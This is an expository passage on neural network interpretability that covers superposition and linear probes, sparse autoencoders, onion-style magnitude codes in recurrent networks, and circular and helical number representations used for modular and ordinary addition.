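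Even so, reading out every feature at once with linear probes can be inaccurate at realistic widths. Suppose again that 100 of a million features are active, each with value 1, and that their directions in 4,096 dimensions are random. The interference on each probe then has a standard deviation of √(100/4096), or 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so an inactive feature exceeds it about 0.07% of the time. With a million features, that gives roughly 700 false alarms per input, compared with 100 active features. Reducing the false alarms to one per input would take about 9,000 dimensions.

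A researcher who tested only one of these probes would notice nothing wrong, because its AUROC would be above 0.9999. Linear probes could therefore score as highly as they do on real models even if no linear readout could recover all of a layer's features.

### Sparse autoencoders as one-step decoders

ℓ₁ minimization requires the feature directions, and nobody knows these for a trained network. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, describe the classical remedy, called sparse coding. It alternates between two steps: finding sparse values for each activation vector with the directions held fixed, and adjusting the directions to fit those values. Real activations never fit a sparse sum exactly, so the first step minimizes

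‖h − (x₁W₁ + … + x_mW_m)‖² + λ(|x₁| + … + |x_m|),

where λ sets how much a larger sum of values counts against a better fit. Solving this for millions of activation vectors is slow.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a larger one, replaces the search with a single step. Its encoder computes ReLU(Vh + c), a long list of numbers called latents, most of which are zero. Its decoder multiplies each latent by a learned direction and adds up the results to reconstruct h. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes this as amortized inference, because training the encoder once replaces a separate search for each h. The encoder's answer may differ from the best sparse one, and this difference is called the amortization gap.

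The three directions in the plane show what a one-step encoder can miss. A latent for the second feature should be zero when only the first or only the third is active, and should equal the second feature's value, however small, when only the second is active. Matching small values rules out a constant inside the ReLU, so the weighted sum must be zero or negative for the first direction, (1, 0), and the third, (0, 1). The second direction, (0.6, 0.8), is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the third, so the sum is also zero or negative there, and the latent never becomes active. ℓ₁ minimization gets this case right because it compares complete sets of feature values, whereas the encoder computes each latent independently.

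O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the gap can't be zero when there are more features than dimensions and two or more features may be active together. For a latent to match its feature correctly when any other feature is also active, its weights must be at right angles to the direction of every other feature. Such weights exist for all features only if no feature's direction is a linear combination of the others, which is possible for at most d features. The theorem does not establish how large the gap is, and an encoder may do well on the inputs that occur in practice.

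Vompa measured how much a better encoder helps on real activations. One encoder refines its first estimate by repeatedly correcting all the latents at once. Another searches for the best-matching direction, subtracts it, and repeats. Each autoencoder could use 32 latents per input. Vompa replaced the original activations with the reconstructions and recorded how much the model's loss rose.

| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: rise in loss | Qwen3-4B: rise in loss |
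|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| 16 rounds of correction | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| 32 steps of search | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.041 |

The stepwise search performed best on both models. Repeated correction improved results on CLIP but worsened them on Qwen3-4B, a language model. Vompa's explanation is that a few latents in the language model have very large values, and subtracting these first keeps them from distorting the estimates of the small ones.

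The main problem may be the SAE's learned directions rather than its encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues simulated up to 10,000 features and withheld certain combinations from training. For example, a feature might occur only with a second feature in training and only with a third in the test. With the true directions, a search for sparse values led to about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, regardless of the number of features. Replacing an SAE's encoder with the same search while keeping its learned directions hardly helped, because many of those directions were wrong. With up to about 500 features, classical sparse coding found good directions and beat a linear probe on new combinations, with 92% accuracy against 83%. With 5,000 features, its directions were also poor.

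On real activations, the differences were small. Across eight text classification tasks on Gemma-2-2B, classifiers trained on sparse-coding values averaged 95.8%, those trained on raw activations 95.6%, and those trained on SAE latents 94.6%. None of these tasks withheld combinations of features, so they did not test the setting where the simulations had shown a large advantage.

### Evidence from language models

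Tokens are one kind of feature that language models must represent in superposition, because a model's output map contains a vector for each of more than 50,000 tokens, and these vectors have at most a few thousand dimensions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined these vectors in four families of open models. They found that the squared overlaps between vectors shrink roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, as they do for vectors spread almost evenly through the space. In 4,096 dimensions, this gives a typical overlap of about 1/64.

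Tokens are a special case because they can be counted. For features such as "mentions a food", nobody knows how many a layer stores or how many are active at once, so we can't use the formulas to tell whether a given model has passed the limit of linear readout. The additive form is also an assumption. Klindt and colleagues found that an image model's activations for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball were close to the sum of its activations for each object alone. They found the same with photographs of a dog and a cat and in ten further examples, but this is a small sample. The theory also gives each feature a single direction, which does not suit a quantity that varies along a curve or a code that separates items by magnitude.

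The theorems on exact recovery also assume exact sparsity, meaning that at most k features are active and nothing else contributes to the activation vector. Versions that tolerate noise guarantee only an approximate answer, with an error that depends on the size of the noise. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) postulates exact sparsity and derives predictions from it. If the postulate holds and the feature values vary enough, any other set of directions that describes the activations equally well must use either more directions or at least twice as many active features. Small SAEs should then find the most common features, and larger SAEs should find those same features plus rarer ones.

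They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, while at most 15% of principal components were shared.

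Random directions in thousands of dimensions would almost never match this closely, so this test is more demanding than some common ones. Shi and colleagues note that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values still scored close to fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations. But the matches do not establish exact sparsity, because a model with only roughly sparse activations could also have stable common directions. About 30% of the directions in the SAE with 4,096 latents also did not persist. Under the theory, these are mixtures of features that larger SAEs separate.

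It is also unclear whether language models themselves use features that only a nonlinear decoder can recover. Each unit in the next layer has the same limit as a linear probe, but several layers could refine an estimate step by step. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can do this kind of iterative decoding, but how far trained language models do so is unknown.

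## A sequence stored by magnitude in a small recurrent network

A small recurrent network that has learned to repeat a list of tokens uses nearly the same directions for every position in the list and marks the position by magnitude. The first token makes a large contribution to the activation vector, the second a smaller one, and so on. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) called this an onion representation, because a decoder can read each token only after removing the ones before it. In superposition, by contrast, each feature has its own direction, although the directions overlap. BlueDot's network also stored country as a magnitude, but country is a single yes/no feature, while the onion code holds up to nine tokens.

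### The task and the gates

A recurrent network reads tokens one at a time and updates a single activation vector, its state, after each one. Csordás and colleagues generated a million random sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. A marker after each sequence signalled the network to start repeating it, so by then the state had to contain everything needed for the repetition. During the repetition, the network received each token it had just output as its next input, and its encoding of the sequence depends on this feedback.

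The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update their state by the rule

h_t = (1 − z_t)·h_{t−1} + z_t·u_t.

Here u_t is new content computed from the current token and the old state, and z_t is the update gate. Each activation has its own gate value, from 0, which preserves the old value, to 1, which overwrites it.

A token's weight in the final state is its own gate value multiplied by (1 − z) for each later token, where z is that later token's gate value. If the gate value stays at 1/2, three tokens have weights of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so the last token dominates. For the first token to dominate, the gate value must fall over the sequence. Gate values of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/16 give weights of about 0.391, 0.156 and 0.063, each 0.4 times the one before.

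The gates of a network with 64 activations closed in this way, gradually and all together. In a network with 1,024 activations, each gate closed sharply at its own time. Different groups of activations therefore froze after different tokens, which gave each position a separate subspace.

### Peeling off three tokens

To isolate the principle, Csordás and colleagues built a toy model that adds the first token's vector at full size and multiplies the scale by 0.4 for each later token. As the model repeats the sequence, it subtracts each output token's vector at the same scale used to add it. They trained only the token vectors and the output map, and all five runs reached perfect accuracy.

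Suppose the tokens a, b and c have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The sequence b, a, b then gives the state

1·(0, 1, 0) + 0.4·(1, 0, 0) + 0.16·(0, 1, 0) = (0.4, 1.16, 0).

| Step | State | Largest entry | Output | Subtract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 1.16, 0) | 1.16 | b | 1·(0, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.16, 0) | 0.4 | a | 0.4·(1, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0.16, 0) | 0.16 | b | 0.16·(0, 1, 0) |

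In the first step, the decoder subtracts only 1, the scale of the first position, because subtracting the whole 1.16 would also erase the third token. The scale factor has to be small enough that later tokens can't outweigh an earlier one. With a factor of 0.4, all later contributions together stay below 0.4/(1 − 0.4) = 0.67 of the current one, even if every later token is the same. Any factor below one half meets this condition. With a factor of 0.6, the decoder would misread the first token of the sequence a, b, b, b, because b's entry would be 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.176, while a's would be 1.

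A linear probe can read the first token from this state but not the second. The entry for b has eight possible values, depending on where b occurs:

| Value of the entry | First token is b | Second token is b | Third token is b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no |
| 0.16 | no | no | yes |
| 0.4 | no | yes | no |
| 0.56 | no | yes | yes |
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 1.16 | yes | no | yes |
| 1.4 | yes | yes | no |
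| 1.56 | yes | yes | yes |

As the entry grows, the answer changes once for the first token, three times for the second and seven times for the third. For position j it changes 2^j − 1 times, which is 511 for the ninth token. A single threshold can capture only one change, and the entries for a and c don't help, because the code treats all tokens alike. A readout that predicts all positions at once has to reproduce all of these changes, while the stepwise decoder only has to find the largest entry at each step.

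In this toy model the state is a sum of vectors, one for each token in its position, which is almost the definition of a linear representation. But "b is first" and "b is third" have exactly the same direction. Garg and colleagues could make linear probes work when all features had *nearly* the same direction, but here there is no difference in direction for a probe to use. Linear accessibility clearly fails here, but whether the onion code refutes the strong linear representation hypothesis depends on whether two features may share one direction.

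### Testing the trained networks

Csordás and colleagues first looked for a separate subspace for each position. They trained a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then ran two sequences through the network, replaced the values in some positions' dimensions of the first state with those from the second, and checked whether the network output the second sequence's tokens at those positions and the first sequence's tokens elsewhere. In a second version, they looked for subspaces that store pairs of neighboring tokens.

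The third intervention tested the onion code. To replace the token at position j, it adds s_j·(e_new − e_old) to the state, where each token has a learned vector e and

s_j = gγ^j + βj + b

is a learned scale whose main part shrinks exponentially with j. The table gives each network's accuracy on the task and how often each intervention produced the intended sequence.

| Activations in the state | Task accuracy | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion edit |
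|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The tests differed in difficulty because the first changed about half of the positions at once and the others changed only one token. The pair test is the fairer comparison with the onion edit, and it failed just as badly on the two smallest networks. When Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, which removes the exponential decay, the onion edit succeeded only 21% of the time.

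The onion edit also worked on the largest networks, which have a subspace for each position. Its scales can differ between activations, so it can mimic groups of activations that freeze at different times. Its success is therefore evidence for a magnitude code only where the linear interventions fail. Because the scales can differ, a token's direction may also change somewhat between positions in the small networks, so the toy model's single shared direction is an idealization.

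### Feedback and the size of the network

Csordás and colleagues point to the number of directions to explain why the larger networks found a linear solution. A linear code has to distinguish all 30 × 9 = 270 combinations of token and position, while an onion code needs only 30 directions and a set of scales. A state with 1,024 activations has plenty of room for 270 directions, but one with 64 has little.

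Lack of room can't be the whole explanation, however. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks that received a blank token instead of their own output during the repetition. With 64 activations, these networks learned the task perfectly and stored the sequence in a mostly linear form. Several readouts, each trained on the final states of 64-activation networks, recovered the following shares of sequences:

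| Readout | Network trained with feedback | Network trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1% | 89% |
| MLP probe | 4% | 95% |
| New GRU decoder without feedback | 25% | 98% |
| New GRU decoder with feedback | 98% | 100% |
| Onion probe | 97% | 96% |

These scores must count complete sequences, since guessing would get 3% of single tokens right. A linear probe that always recovered the first token could therefore still score close to zero. The onion probe repeats the steps of the three-token example but picks each token with a small MLP, which is probably why it also succeeds on networks without an onion code. The onion edit separates the two kinds of network better, with scores of 87% and 41%.

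So 64 activations are enough for a mostly linear code, and the onion code appears when the network also has feedback. With 48 activations, the network without feedback no longer learned the task well, while the one with feedback still repeated 95% of sequences.

The 128- and 256-activation networks fall between the extremes and seem to rely on pairs. Pairs also suit a network with feedback, because it can match the token it has just output to the first half of a stored pair and then output the second half. This can't be the only mechanism, since a repeated token would match two pairs.

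### Packing numbers as digits

A decimal number is an onion code with a single direction. In 0.73, the digit 7 is scaled by 1/10 and the digit 3 by 1/100. The packing formula of Elhage and colleagues, t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z, stores x = 0.7 and y = 0.3 as 0.73 when Z = 10.

Unpacking starts with rounding t down to x, which ReLU units can approximate with a staircase. For each k from 1 to 9, two units produce one step:

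(ReLU(t − k/10 + ε) − ReLU(t − k/10)) / (10ε).

This is 0 when t is well below k/10 and 0.1 once t reaches k/10, with a steep ramp of width ε in between. The nine steps add up to x and use 18 units. Computing y takes no further steps, because y = 10(t − x). Packing also requires rounding x, which takes another 18 units, so the total is 36, or 4(Z − 1) for a general Z.

Elhage and colleagues counted 12 units for each of the Z levels, or 36 at Z = 3. Sharing the steps between x and y reduces this to 8, plus whatever carries the unrounded numbers past the units. If x and y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, keeping only one of them, or only their average, leaves a total squared error of 1/12. Ideal packing, with x read as the middle of its level, reduces this to 1/(12Z²), which is one ninth as much at Z = 3. The ramps reduce this advantage, but Elhage and colleagues found that packing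 still did better with ramps as wide as 0.1.

Noise is a more serious obstacle. An error in t becomes ten times larger in y, and would become 100 times larger in a third packed value. Near a step, even a tiny error can make both values wrong. For example, 0.698 stands for x = 0.6 and y = 0.98, but an error of 0.004 changes it to 0.702, which stands for x = 0.7 and y = 0.02. In a layer that also holds many features in superposition, interference acts as noise. In the earlier example with 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the interference had a standard deviation of 0.16, which is larger than a whole step.

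Elhage and colleagues doubted that large models do much packing, partly because most computation needs the unpacked numbers, so packing would help only if it saved space across many layers between uses. They also noted that their comparison used a single dimension and values that are always active, conditions in which superposition helps least. They suspected that superposition would be a more efficient way to save space in large models. Even if packing does occur, they were not very worried about it, because researchers could reverse-engineer the units that pack and unpack. It would be a fundamental problem only if a network did complex computation directly on the packed values.

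The GRU avoids the hardest part of this scheme, which is rounding. Tokens are already discrete, so the network doesn't have to round them before storing them. During the repetition, choosing a single output token does the rounding, and feedback gives the network that token's exact vector to subtract. A network without feedback would have to round internally, which may be why the 64-activation networks trained without feedback did not learn an onion code.

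Numerical precision still limits how many tokens fit. bf16, a 16-bit format common in training, keeps about 8 significant binary digits, so a number just above 1 can have a rounding error of up to 0.0039. With a factor of 0.4, the seventh token has a scale of 0.0041, and the next two have scales smaller than that error. Yet Csordás and colleagues found that GRUs learned the code easily in bf16, possibly because many activations hold redundant copies and their errors average out. They did not measure the code's capacity.

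### What normalization removes

Transformers use layer normalization, which seems to interfere with magnitude codes. It subtracts the mean of an activation vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned scales and shifts. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that the resulting vectors all lie on one ellipsoid, whatever the length of the original vector. In the usual design, each block receives a normalized copy of the activation vector and adds its output to the original. A block's computation therefore depends far more on the vector's direction than on its scale, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains.

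Experiments on the overall length of activation vectors are consistent with this. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes on vectors rescaled to length 1 did about as well as probes on the original vectors, while probes given only the length stayed near chance. Length still affected the output. When they steered a model strongly toward a concept, letting the vector grow slightly lowered the text's perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is under the model) by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in how strongly the text expressed the concept.

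There is some contrary evidence from models with standard layer normalization. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that magnitude carries information about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. It presents this as a working hypothesis that may not hold for RMSNorm, a variant of layer normalization that many recent models use.

None of this rules out an onion code, which depends on the relative sizes of contributions within one vector. Doubling the state (0.4, 1.16, 0) gives (0.8, 2.32, 0), and dividing each vector by its length gives the same result. This preserves the ratios, so the largest entry is still b's. Normalization makes the subtraction harder, because a block has to remove 1 from the first vector and 2 from the second, but its normalized input is the same for both. A network could still subtract the right amount if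 the vector's length were predictable. The onion probe uses layer normalization inside its classifier, where it greatly speeds up training, presumably because the remainder shrinks at every step and normalization restores its size.

Transformers have less need for such a code for sequences, since attention gives them access to earlier tokens and they don't have to store the whole sequence in one vector. Csordás and colleagues thought the code might appear anyway, because large language models also fit a very large number of features into comparatively few dimensions. They did not test this. In the table of known counterexamples compiled by Lee and colleagues, the only network with an onion code is the GRU.

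### Newer recurrent models

Several recent language models have returned to a state of fixed size. In linear attention, the state is a matrix S that stores pairs of a key vector k and a value vector v:

S_t = α_t·S_{t−1} + k_t·v_tᵀ.

Multiplying the transposed state by a key retrieves the key's value, plus interference from other keys that point in similar directions. If α_t is below 1, old pairs fade exponentially, so pairs of different ages have different scales. This could in principle support an onion code in which the latest item has the largest magnitude.

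The evidence suggests that these models use directions instead. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) tested recall of randomly paired tokens. The number of pairs a model could retrieve grew in proportion to the size of its state, at about one pair for every 32 numbers, and versions with decay learned more slowly than those without. They also trained models to copy a sequence with all changes to the state switched off during copying. Under those conditions, a model can't remove items from its state as it outputs them, but linear-attention models still learned to copy with dedicated training.

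*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) reverse-engineers the same kind of recall in Mamba, which also has a fixed-size state. Mamba assigns nearly perpendicular directions to the tokens and finds a value by matching the query to its key. The required state size grows in proportion to the number of key-value pairs and only logarithmically with the vocabulary size. However, recall of pairs in any order is a poor setting for finding onion codes, because reading the ninth item from an onion code would require removing the eight before it.

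Tasks with a fixed order are a better test. In *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) studied small recurrent networks that must output each input after a set delay. According to Shi and colleagues, a ReLU readout favors keeping an item on the far side of the readout direction, where the ReLU sets its contribution to zero, until the item is due and lines up with that direction. An item's age is then encoded by direction rather than size. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) trained networks to remember two inputs and output them in order after a delay. The networks' states lay on a doughnut-shaped surface that changed shape during recall.

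The usual tools would probably miss an onion code in a full-size language model. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Mamba and on the transformer Pythia and found counterparts for 99.98% of the features. But a sparse autoencoder describes each feature by a direction, so it can't separate two items that share a direction and differ only in scale. A search for onion codes would have to subtract each decoded item, at the scale for its position, before looking for the next.

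## Days of the week and numbers arranged on circles

A sparse autoencoder describes each feature by a single direction, but a group of its directions can reveal a two-dimensional feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used such groups to find circles in two language models. The days of the week lie around one circle in calendar order, and the months lie around another. A linear probe can pick out any single day, but reading the angle takes a nonlinear operation, as does adding two angles to work out which day comes three days after Friday.

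### Finding features that need a plane

Training pushes a sparse autoencoder to use few latents at a time, so it tends to cover a circle with many directions, each responsible for a short arc, instead of two axes. Neighboring directions on the circle have a high cosine similarity, so Engels and colleagues grouped the directions by similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. They found circles for weekdays and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and a circle for the years of the 20th century in GPT-2.

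Two features can also fill a plane without forming a two-dimensional feature. Latitude and longitude are an example, because they vary more or less independently. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting the axes can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Dog breeds would be an example of parts that are never active together if each breed had its own direction.

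Real data rarely meets these conditions exactly, so two indices measure how close each plane comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over 1,000 rotations of the axes. It stays high for points on a circle because, at any rotation, x² + y² = 1 allows at most two values of y for each x. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band across the plane. A large share suggests that the feature is mostly inactive along one direction, as it would be if the plane combined separate features that are not active at the same time.

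When Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by the two scores combined, weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. They could not explain why they found so few other interpretable features of this kind. The scores are purely statistical, so they do not show whether the model uses the plane.

### Moving a day around its circle

To test whether the models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday prompts and 143 of the 144 month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 weekday prompts and 125 month prompts correctly. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as guessing would, even though it also represents weekdays and months on circles.

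In Llama and Mistral, they fitted a linear map from the activation at the word "Monday" to the point

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)),

where d is the number of the day. They then moved the activation's position in this plane to the point for another day and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. Any remaining information about the day had to come from the plane. In the early layers, this edit shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

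Edits in the plane found by the sparse autoencoder also shifted Mistral's answer toward the target. At layer 8, the target answer scored 2.58 above the original answer on average after edits in the fitted plane, and 2.01 above it after edits in the autoencoder's plane. At layer 6, edits in the plane fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect, while edits in the autoencoder's plane still put the target 2.32 ahead. Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and found that Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

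### What a linear probe can read from a circle

Suppose the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Projecting each day onto Wednesday's direction gives 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and less for the rest. A threshold of 0.8 therefore picks out Wednesday. The same method works for each of the other days. It also works for the weekend, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbors.

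A line crosses a circle at most twice, so a single threshold can only pick out a run of neighboring days. It can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four. The days switch between these two groups six times around the circle, so a polynomial readout needs degree 3 to separate them.

A single weighted sum also can't give the number of the day. Any weighted sum rises over one half of the circle and falls over the other, whereas the number rises steadily from 0 on Monday to 6 on Sunday and then drops back to 0. The best linear fit explains 66% of the variance in the number. Recovering the number exactly requires two weighted sums and the arctangent, a nonlinear function that turns them into an angle.

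As Engels and colleagues acknowledge, the circle is linear in that it lies in a fixed plane whose contribution the model can add to those of other features, but nonlinear in that no single direction represents the feature.

### Adding two angles

Suppose a linear probe receives two points, one for the starting day at angle a and one for the number of days to add at angle b. Its score has the form f(a) + g(b). The seven combinations that lead to Thursday include every starting day once and every number of days once, and the same holds for every other answer. The average score is the same for all seven answers, so no threshold can separate one answer from the rest. With only two positions on each circle, this is the XOR problem.

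Products solve it:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b.

Each month is a step of 30 degrees. October is at 300 degrees, or (0.5, −0.87), and "four months" is at 120 degrees, or (−0.5, 0.87). The first line gives −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5 and the second gives 0.43 + 0.43 = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, which is February.

The last step is linear. A candidate month at angle c gets the score

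cos(a + b) · cos c + sin(a + b) · sin c = cos(a + b − c),

in which cos c and sin c are fixed weights. February scores 1, January and March score 0.87, and the model picks the highest.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this method, later named the Clock algorithm, in a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113. The network places every number on five circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number n is at angle 2πkn/113, so counting from 0 to 112 goes around k times. One circle would not be reliable enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990. Adding the scores from all five circles separates the right answer more clearly from the wrong ones.

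The network's output depends on ten directions in the 512 activations of its ReLU layer, two for each circle. Projections onto these directions matched cos(a + b) and sin(a + b), with 93 to 98% of the variance explained. Keeping only these ten directions halved the network's loss, and removing them made the network perform worse than guessing. The sum is therefore linearly accessible in the ReLU layer's output.

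Part of the multiplication happens in the attention step, which averages the vectors V(a) and V(b) of the two numbers with weights that themselves depend on the numbers. If A is the weight on the first number, the average equals

½(V(a) + V(b)) + (A − ½)(V(a) − V(b)).

In this network, A − ½ is close to a multiple of cos a − cos b, up to a shift of the angles. The vectors also contain cosines, so multiplying out the second term gives products such as cos a · cos b. Two of the four attention heads work this way.

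For 433 of the ReLU layer's 512 units, a polynomial of degree 2 in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in the unit's output. Replacing these units' outputs with the polynomials raised the loss by only 3%. Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the ReLU units produce these polynomials.

### Doubling an angle with ReLU units

An explanation came from networks that can't multiply in the attention step. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and held the attention weights constant in some of them, so that attention could only add the two vectors. These networks learned a different method, the Pizza algorithm. It starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle, which is

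cos((a − b)/2) · (cos((a + b)/2), sin((a + b)/2)).

The midpoint lies in the direction of half the desired angle, or exactly opposite if the first factor is negative. Doubling the angle gives a + b in both cases, because 180 degrees becomes 360. ReLU units can approximate this doubling through absolute values, since

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

with an error of at most 0.17. The same formula with axes turned by 45 degrees approximates sin 2t.

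For three months after October, the two points are at 300 degrees (October) and 90 degrees (three months). Their midpoint is (0.25, 0.067), which is at 15 degrees. The first difference of absolute values is 0.25 − 0.067 = 0.183, and the same difference on the turned axes is 0.095. Together they give an angle of 27 degrees, and the nearest month is January, at 30 degrees. The calculation needs four absolute values, or eight ReLU units.

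The trained networks use more units and get closer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, examined how each unit's input and output weights fit together. A unit that responds most strongly to midpoints at angle φ contributes to the output at angle 2φ, and the angles φ are spread almost evenly around the circle. In BlueDot's network, adding up evenly spaced ReLU units gave a distance. For n such units and a point at distance r and angle θ, weighting each output by cos 2φ before adding gives roughly

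(n/3π) · r · cos 2θ,

and weighting by sin 2φ gives the matching sine. Yip and colleagues describe the layer as approximating an integral, with each unit supplying one rectangle under the curve. They used this description to bound the layer's error without running the network on every input.

The sum also shows how ReLU units stand in for products. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then r · sin 2θ equals 2xy/r, which is a product divided by the distance from the center. Without constants inside them, ReLU units can't do better at every scale, because doubling x and y doubles their outputs but quadruples the product. The distance r therefore remains in the Pizza algorithm's scores:

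|cos((a − b)/2)| · cos(a + b − c).

When the two points are opposite each other, the first factor is zero. One example is "four months after October", which multiplication handled correctly. The points are at 300 and 120 degrees, so their midpoint is the center of the circle. Every other pair of opposite points has the same midpoint, whatever its sum, so no readout of the midpoint can recover the answer.

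The extra factor also distinguishes the two algorithms. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. Three circles together gave 91.4% accuracy. The network had also learned three companion circles with the angles doubled, so that opposite points coincide, and all six together gave 100%. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock algorithm, although wider ones needed more attention to do so.

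Only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers on circles, and among networks with two to four layers, 6 to 12% did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Yip and colleagues tested their explanation only on networks with constant attention, so it is still partly unclear how the ReLU layer works in the network of Nanda and colleagues, though its near-quadratic units would suit the same kind of sum.

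A circle can also go unnoticed if researchers put the numbers in the wrong order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. Earlier work had found that such networks seem to use every frequency at once, which suggested a much less interpretable method than the one for addition. But every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁶, which is 1 again. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the network's circles become visible, and the network multiplies by adding angles. As in Othello-GPT, the code looked complicated only because the researchers' labels did not match it.

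### Numbers on a helix

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, without a fixed modulus. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They propose that these models store a number n as

h ≈ C · B(n),

where C is a fitted matrix and B(n) contains n itself and the cosine and sine of 2πn/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line with a single circle would trace a helix, like a spiral staircase, and they use the same name for a line with four circles.

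The circle with period 10 gives a number's last digit, and the one with period 100 gives its rough position. For 27 + 58, the angles on the first circle are 252 and 288 degrees, which add up to 180 after subtracting a full turn and represent a last digit of 5. On the second circle, the angles are 97.2 and 208.8 degrees, which add up to 306 and represent 85. Neighboring numbers are 36 degrees apart on the first circle and only 3.6 degrees apart on the second, but because the first gives the last digit, the second only has to place the sum within about 5 of its true value. Neither circle can distinguish 85 from 185, so the model would need the line or some other information to do that.

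Kantamneni and Tegmark tested how much of the useful information the helix captures. They changed the first number in a problem, ran GPT-J on the changed problem, replaced the new number's activation with various approximations of the original number's activation, and measured how much the original answer's score rose. The table gives each rise as a percentage of the rise from inserting the whole original activation. The polynomial has terms up to degree 9, so it has as many terms as the helix.

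| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix preserves 86% of the effect of the whole activation and does clearly better than the principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the good fit doesn't come from flexibility alone. But for division, multiplication and the equation, the principal components do better, which suggests that the model stores information about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

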